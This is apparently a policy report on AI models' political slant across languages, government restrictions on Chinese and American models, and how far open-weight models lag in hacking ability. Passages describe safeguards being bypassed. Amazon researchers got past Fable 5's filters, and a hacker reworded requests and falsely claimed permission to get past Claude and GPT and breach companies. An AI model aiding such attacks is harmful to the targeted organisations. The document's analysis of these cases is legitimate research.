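Companies don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media and checked whether the models completed them. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. These models had probably seen the state media during training.

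### The retraining experiment

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the training of Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and dates;
- a random sample of Chinese web text with the state media taken out.

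Each version then received the same kind of English-language post-training. The researchers asked the versions 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with the original model's. If the extra text had no effect, a retrained version would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

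The researchers further trained versions of the model on up to 64,000 examples of each kind of text, then asked, "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the version trained on general web text both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered no and described China's system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

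This is strong evidence that scripted news can cause slant, because the versions differed only in their training text. It is weaker evidence of the effect's size in a commercial model, which is trained on a much larger mix of text and goes through far more post-training. Waight and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the companies' methods.

The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. It also appeared in English. If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

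### The same question in two languages

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which answer came from the question asked in Chinese. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive whenever it answered in Chinese.

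The researchers then extended the comparison to other models, using language models as judges. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap also appeared in answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that when researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'"

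The researchers also tested the models on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of the local language, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Sweden. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest media, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. This is only a correlation, and people in less free countries may write favourably about their governments for reasons other than state media, including fear. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of media is the explanation that best fits them all. Tang reports that they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots this way.

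The models in the paper are now several generations old, so the researchers have repeated the main tests on newer ones. For their online *Model Audit*, they put 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap therefore persists in newer models, including some from companies that the paper didn't cover.

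The updated results leave out any question that a model refused in either language. That removes 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, possibly including some of the most sensitive ones. Four of the six language models that judged the answers were also being tested.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had an unusually small gap between languages because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 59% of pairs. In English, for example, the model described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

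*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares the models with each other as well as across languages. It uses many pairwise comparisons to place every combination of model and language on one scale, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages. Its odds of giving the more pro-China answer were about 40 times those of an average model. If an average model gave the more pro-China answer in half its comparisons, DeepSeek V4 Pro would do so in about 98%. Someone who wants a less official answer gains little by asking DeepSeek V4 Pro in English, but a great deal by switching to almost any other model.

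The pattern across countries has also persisted. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers report that the less open a country's media are, the more GPT-5.5's answers in the local language favour those in power. Their *Cross-National Audit* found that GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of these questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. Switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 therefore gets a user many more answers, but they may still be slanted if the user asks in the language of a country without a free press.

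### Changing the model or changing the language

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, by Ying Ying Lim and Paul Röttger, separates the effect of a model's country from the effect of the language of the request. Two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, answered the study's 36,000 requests for letters, report outlines and other texts. Half the requests concerned Chinese issues and half American ones, and each appeared in both English and Chinese. Another language model rated each text's stance on the issue from wholly positive to wholly negative.

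The table averages the results of the two models from each country. It counts texts that were mostly or wholly positive about Chinese issues, and texts mostly or wholly negative about American ones.

| Models and language | Positive about Chinese issues | Negative about American issues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, in Chinese | 39% | 30% |
| Chinese models, in English | 14% | 19% |
| American models, in Chinese | 27% | 12% |
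| American models, in English | 12% | 14% |

When users ask a Chinese model about China in Chinese, 39% of the texts it writes are positive. Switching to an American model lowers that share to 27%, switching to English lowers it to 14%, and doing both lowers it to 12%. On American issues, switching models has a larger effect than switching languages. Using an American model lowers the share of negative texts from 30% to 12%, while using English lowers it to 19%.

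Across all 60 issues, language and country of origin had effects of similar size. On Lim and Röttger's scale, where 0 means no difference, the models' positions differed by an average of 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin. Chinese and American models differed most on subjects such as the treatment of the Uyghurs and control over Tibet, so switching models still matters there. All four models are old, and the study measured whether a text was positive or negative, not whether it was accurate.

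Taiwan's sovereignty is an exception to the finding that language matters more for Chinese issues. Switching from a Chinese to an American model changed the results far more than switching languages, which made little difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested ten American and six Chinese models on ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and Traditional Chinese. By the study's scoring, the American models passed 81% of the questions in Chinese and 88% in English, while the Chinese models passed 25% in Chinese and 17% in English.

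The author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so a neutral account of the dispute could fail. The scores therefore measure agreement with Taiwan's position more than accuracy. But the gap between American and Chinese models is too large for a few doubtful judgements to explain, and CEIAS's results for Qwen 3.5 on Taiwan are consistent with this gap.

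Ko's conclusions about language are much weaker. According to the abstract, 15 of the 17 models changed position with the language, but the detailed results show a difference for only 12, usually of one or two questions. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that its makers may have trained it to promote Beijing's views to foreigners. Ko reports this gap as statistically significant, but it rests on four questions. An exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better, gives a 12.5% chance that a gap at least this one-sided would arise at random.

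The two studies disagree less than they seem to. China has a fixed official position on Taiwan's status, and Chinese companies have strong reason to train their models to repeat it in all languages. On broader subjects, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governing, a model's answers can depend more on its training text in the language of the question.

### When switching gets a better political answer

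The Oversight Board's report does not include the individual responses, so readers can't calculate how much refusals overlap for every pair of models. But it does describe how often three of the models refused to write flyers about named leaders. The table shows refusals out of five attempts.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
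| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 45 | 26 | 11 | 11 |

All 11 of Llama's refusals concerned leaders whom Claude refused to criticise every time, so both models block those 11 of the 45 requests. If they refused independently, both would block only about 6. Claude also blocks every request that Gemini 3 Pro refuses, so a user refused by Llama or Gemini 3 Pro gains nothing by trying Claude.

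A user who starts with Claude does better. Llama would write 15 of the 26 flyers that Claude refused, but none of those about Xi or the Thai king. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash would write all 26. These numbers are small and come from one wording of the request, but they show that models from three American companies can be cautious about the same rulers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive countries, and DeepSeek V3.2 refused 35%. The Board gives no counts by leader for DeepSeek, so the share that both refused is unknown and could be anywhere from none to 35%. Some American models refuse none of these requests, so a user has no good reason to prefer a Chinese model as the second choice.

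Switching to an American model works best when a Chinese restriction blocks a factual question, since American companies follow different rules. It also helps with questions about Taiwan, and when it replaces a model as consistently slanted as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It helps less when a user asks about Chinese politics in Chinese, because both countries' models have learned from Chinese state media. The American model will probably answer, but its answer will tend to be more favourable to Beijing than its answer in English.

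Someone who reads only Chinese could ask in English and translate the reply. The *Model Audit* suggests that translation would preserve much of the difference, because it machine-translated the answers before the judges compared them and still found the gap. But the reply would also contain the biases of English-language text, which Lim and Röttger found more favourable to the United States and more critical of China.

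## June to December 2026: how governments respond

From June 2026 the US government did more to restrict new American models than Chinese ones. An export control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials discussed banning Chinese open-weight models but had not banned them by 18 November. People whose requests were refused by an American model could therefore still use a Chinese one, and for part of June they had fewer American alternatives.

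### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses that test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for such models. Under it, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing models.

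The order did not remove anyone's access to a model, and it does not mention open-weight models. It could widen access to American models, because it directed the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

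Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

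The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same demonstration code, including Kimi and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

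If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did not keep the reported ability from anyone, because a Chinese model already offered it. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so it does not show that Kimi could match Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

The US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned for users worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose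 the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

Fable also returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. So after the government restored their access, some programmers had a new reason to try another model.

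The legal basis for the order is disputed. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, so it is unclear whether giving them access counts as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations do not easily cover such access. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category covering model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

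This was the only American measure in these months that withdrew public access to a model after its release. It applied to a hosted model, which its maker can switch off. Chinese open-weight models remained available.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

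OpenAI agreed to a limited preview and told the government who was taking part, but objected to making this the normal process because it kept the best tools from users and developers. It then scheduled the general release for 9 July, as Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. People outside the preview had to wait about two weeks, but could still use OpenAI's earlier models.

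In mid-July, sources told CNBC that the White House was dictating which companies could use the newest American models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The events of June partly support this, since a company that declines to cooperate now knows the Commerce Department may use export controls against it.

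The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This exemption matters a great deal for switching. The framework also depends on cooperation between American developers and their government, and Moonshot has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy similarly said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

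The exemption also means that a company publishing its weights faces less review than one keeping them private, even though it can't withdraw them if they later prove dangerous. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks just as other developers do, although it also calls a ban on open models a terrible idea.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

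In 2025 a US government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on that list, and licences are hard to get. By June 2026 the Trump administration still hadn't added the companies, because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

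The release of Kimi K3 in mid-July revived the issue. It was close to the best American models, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that supporters of a ban wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. Others feared that American companies would come to depend on Chinese AI.

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an outright ban on Chinese models was not the most likely result. One source expected something "slower and more durable", made up of government purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) noted that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people could download the weights.

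David Sacks, a White House adviser who used to run its AI policy, opposed restrictions on both countries' models. In June he warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy of winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July he accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He also wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, in posts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

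Sacks's argument is strong when a Chinese model that anyone can download does the task equally well. Analyzing Hugging Face's attack log, which GLM-5.2 did, is probably such a task. His other example, Kimi K3 fixing 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, comes from a single developer's account. His principle would also let the least cautious Chinese company set the limit for every American one, and it doesn't cover tasks that Chinese models do badly.

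Many technology companies also opposed a ban. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese open models, according to TechCentral.ie. Nvidia benefits when customers run models on their own hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that he did not support a ban either, although open-weight models compete with his company's products.

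In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) opposes an outright ban because Chinese open-weight models fill gaps that the leading American companies leave in price, self-hosting and security work. But he accepts that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and expects they will soon be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

### From a ban to an accusation of theft

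On 22 July the administration accused Moonshot of copying American technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the company had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table". According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the administration was also defending open-weight models in general. The accusation would let it punish particular Chinese companies without restricting everyone's open models.

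Distillation may not explain much of K3's quality. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think it could account for the model's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would gain from the opposite conclusion. Anthropic has since made distillation harder, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks such technical defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

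As of 18 November, American officials still had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The table shows the main ideas for limiting Chinese models and how each would affect a private US user whose request an American model had refused.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Effect on that user |
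|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Debated in July, not adopted by 18 November | Would end lawful access, though existing copies would still work |
| Entity List | Threatened, not used by 18 November | No direct effect, because it limits sales to the Chinese company |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | None outside government work |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed, not law in October | None outside Defense Department work |
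| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion on 18 November | None, unless a company drops a product the user relies on |

A ban would face legal obstacles as well as practical ones. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

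The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, to say so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage the use of Chinese models without a new restriction that could anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Disclosure wouldn't stop anyone from switching, but it would help people who use a Chinese model without knowing it.

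In Congress, two House committee chairmen are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, argues that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own infrastructure.

### Bans inside government

Governments have found it easier to restrict their own employees than the public. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Texas banned the company's app from state devices and Australia banned its products from federal government systems, but the public could still use them.

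Italy went further in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, on privacy grounds, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was directed at DeepSeek's own service, so people in Italy could still run DeepSeek's weights themselves or use another company's copy.

The two American bills are meant to close this gap for government users by covering products built on Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model and require them to remove such software from their systems. It would allow limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that built its product on Qwen would have to replace the model or give up federal customers.

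Section 1651 would apply to the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai), and extends to models "substantially derived" from theirs through retraining, distillation or merging. That would probably cover Perplexity's R1 1776 and Nous Research's Arete-27B, even though both companies retrained their models to remove Chinese censorship. It would probably not cover Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, since only about 0.04% of the training records that Aleph Alpha examined came from Chinese models. But the bill's wording leaves it open to dispute how much derivation counts as substantial.

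To enforce such rules, agencies will need to know which model each product uses. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Restricting chips instead of models

The clearest new American restriction on Chinese AI in these months came in November, when the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Such access lets a Chinese company train and run models without importing the chips.

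The rules do not affect weights that people have already downloaded or stop an American hosting company from offering a Chinese model to American customers. They could delay future Chinese models or make them less capable, although other chip suppliers and more efficient training could reduce that effect. The rules would therefore mainly affect which models a refused user could choose from in later years.

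Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Chips are a plausible point, since a government can require a licence to ship processors but can't easily stop people from copying a file that is already on thousands of computers.

### China's open-weight policy

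China's government has presented open-weight models as a benefit to other countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and said its development should not be "a solo performance by any single country". He offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and criticised the overuse of national security as a reason to restrict the technology.

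Soni and Singh report that Chinese state media have portrayed open-source releases as a response to an American-led "AI Iron Curtain". *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the proposed ban to American fears of losing a technological monopoly.

This argument gained some force in June, when the US government barred people from two American models because of their nationality. But China also restricts access through its block on ChatGPT, its registration rules and the Ministry of State Security's warning about resellers. Foreigners can freely download Kimi or GLM, while these restrictions leave people in China without comparable lawful access to Claude or ChatGPT.

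Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for publishing weights. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". A company that publishes its weights to win acceptance abroad may stop once it has enough customers.

The Chinese government could also stop companies from releasing open-weight models. In July Uren cited emerging reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including new open-weight models. He thinks a government so concerned with control will not tolerate for long the release of powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Z.ai still released the weights of GLM-5.3 after holding them back for two weeks in August.

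A Chinese restriction on releasing model weights could affect switching more than an American ban on Chinese models would. An American ban would apply mainly to people and companies in the United States, and Chinese developers would keep publishing new weights for everyone else. If China stopped the releases, users in every country would be left with the versions they already had and open-weight models from other countries.

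### European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document how they built the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not ban Chinese models or require tests of their political answers.

The Act exempts models with public weights from the documentation duties if the developer releases them under a free and open-source licence. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

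Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, the Commission could use that power to have the official download page removed and to discourage European companies from offering the model, but it could not retrieve existing copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels research organisation, concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of models that nobody can recall.

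The Act therefore leaves European users whose requests are refused by one model with the same choice of Chinese and American models, unless a developer avoids the EU market. The American order against Anthropic in June did more to limit that choice. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

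## What a restriction in one country still achieves

If people can switch to a less restricted model, the least restricted one may determine what everyone can do, and stricter rules elsewhere may only burden those who follow them. David Sacks used this argument to oppose limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models can already do. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies it to hacking. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing computer systems.

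Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations in total, and he got past those by rewording his requests. Uren thinks a self-hosted Qwen 3.6 could now do the same work. But this hacker never needed a self-hosted model, so the case mainly shows that a weak safeguard achieves little on its own. It is less informative about effective safeguards.

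### When a substitute is good enough

The argument has three premises: a less restricted model exists, the user can reach it, and it can do the job well enough.

For a political question asked outside China, all three usually hold. Explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 takes a paragraph, and even GPT-3.5 refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. Sometimes the user only has to change languages. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. China's rules therefore do little to stop a reader in Paris from getting an answer, although the reader may not notice if the first answer is slanted.

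A modest American model would be good enough to get around China's political restrictions, but people inside China often struggle to reach one because the Chinese and American sides both block access and resellers are unreliable. China's restrictions therefore achieve more inside the country.

The third premise is the doubtful one for an advanced cyberattack. Substitutes exist, and most people can access them, at least through a hosted service. Running the largest ones privately is harder. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, which implies about three trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, nearly 100 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

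A slightly worse model can still explain a historical event, but small weaknesses add up in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the attack in 52% of attempts, while one that succeeds 90% of the time completes it in about 3%. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others, so actual results will differ.

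The evidence is less clear for dangerous biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 is an adequate substitute for those models.

### How far behind the substitutes are

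The capability lag is the time by which one group of models trails another. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability score *θ* and each task a difficulty score *δ*, and estimates the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The American model with a similar ability score was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

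DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance. DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

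The gap varied greatly by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a set of hacking puzzles, it scored an estimated 32%, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%. Someone who switched from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek would therefore have lost much more capability in hacking than in mathematics.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, joined CAISI to examine Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, the strongest American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

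TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts probably understate the difference. In another test, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result was gaining the ability to run any code the model chose. The strongest models achieved this on about 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

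Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the American models' service filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the evaluators did. So if the best American model refused to help an attacker in July, the attacker could switch to Kimi K3 and get substantial help, but much less than the American model could have given.

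Kimi's next version narrowed that gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network with standard defences in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. On the second network, which it had to enter from outside, each successful attack cost about $42.

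Neither model could break into the third network, which was well secured and had no known weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run. Restricting GPT-6 Astra therefore still keeps attackers from a capability they can't get from Kimi. No staff or software actively defended the networks, so all these results overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company.

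Other evaluators have measured the lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models available by July. The research group Epoch AI estimated the general lag, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, estimated the lag in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier closed models' scores.

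| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | The best at each point | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
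| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | About 4.5 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. UK AISI's own estimates of the hacking lag are easier to compare over time. They were 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and its December result suggests the gap has broadly held since.

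A joint report by two House committees, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), concludes that Chinese models are no longer reliably six months behind in hacking. Its main example is GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Barry's broader measure put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the lag has shrunk in at least one important skill but has not disappeared.

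### What a delay is worth

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without the safeguards. The value of that time depends on how long the fixes take.

Suppose a new closed model can break into 1,200 systems, and defenders with access to it repair 200 a month, finishing in six months. Attackers can't use the closed model but eventually get an equally capable open-weight one. The table measures exposure in system-months. One system-month means that attackers can break into one system for one month.

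| Months before attackers get an equal model | Systems still vulnerable then | Months until repairs finish | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 6 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 600 | 3 | 900 |
| 4.5 | 300 | 1.5 | 225 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A delay of 4.5 months covers three quarters of the repair time but removes about 94% of the exposure, because few systems are still unrepaired by then and each stays exposed only briefly. If the delay *L* is shorter than the repair time *R*, the remaining share of exposure is (1 − *L*/*R*)².

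Defenders can lose much of this benefit if the restriction also stops them from using the model. If they start two months late because a filter blocks them or they are waiting for approval, 700 systems are still vulnerable when attackers catch up, and total exposure rises from 225 to 1,225 system-months.

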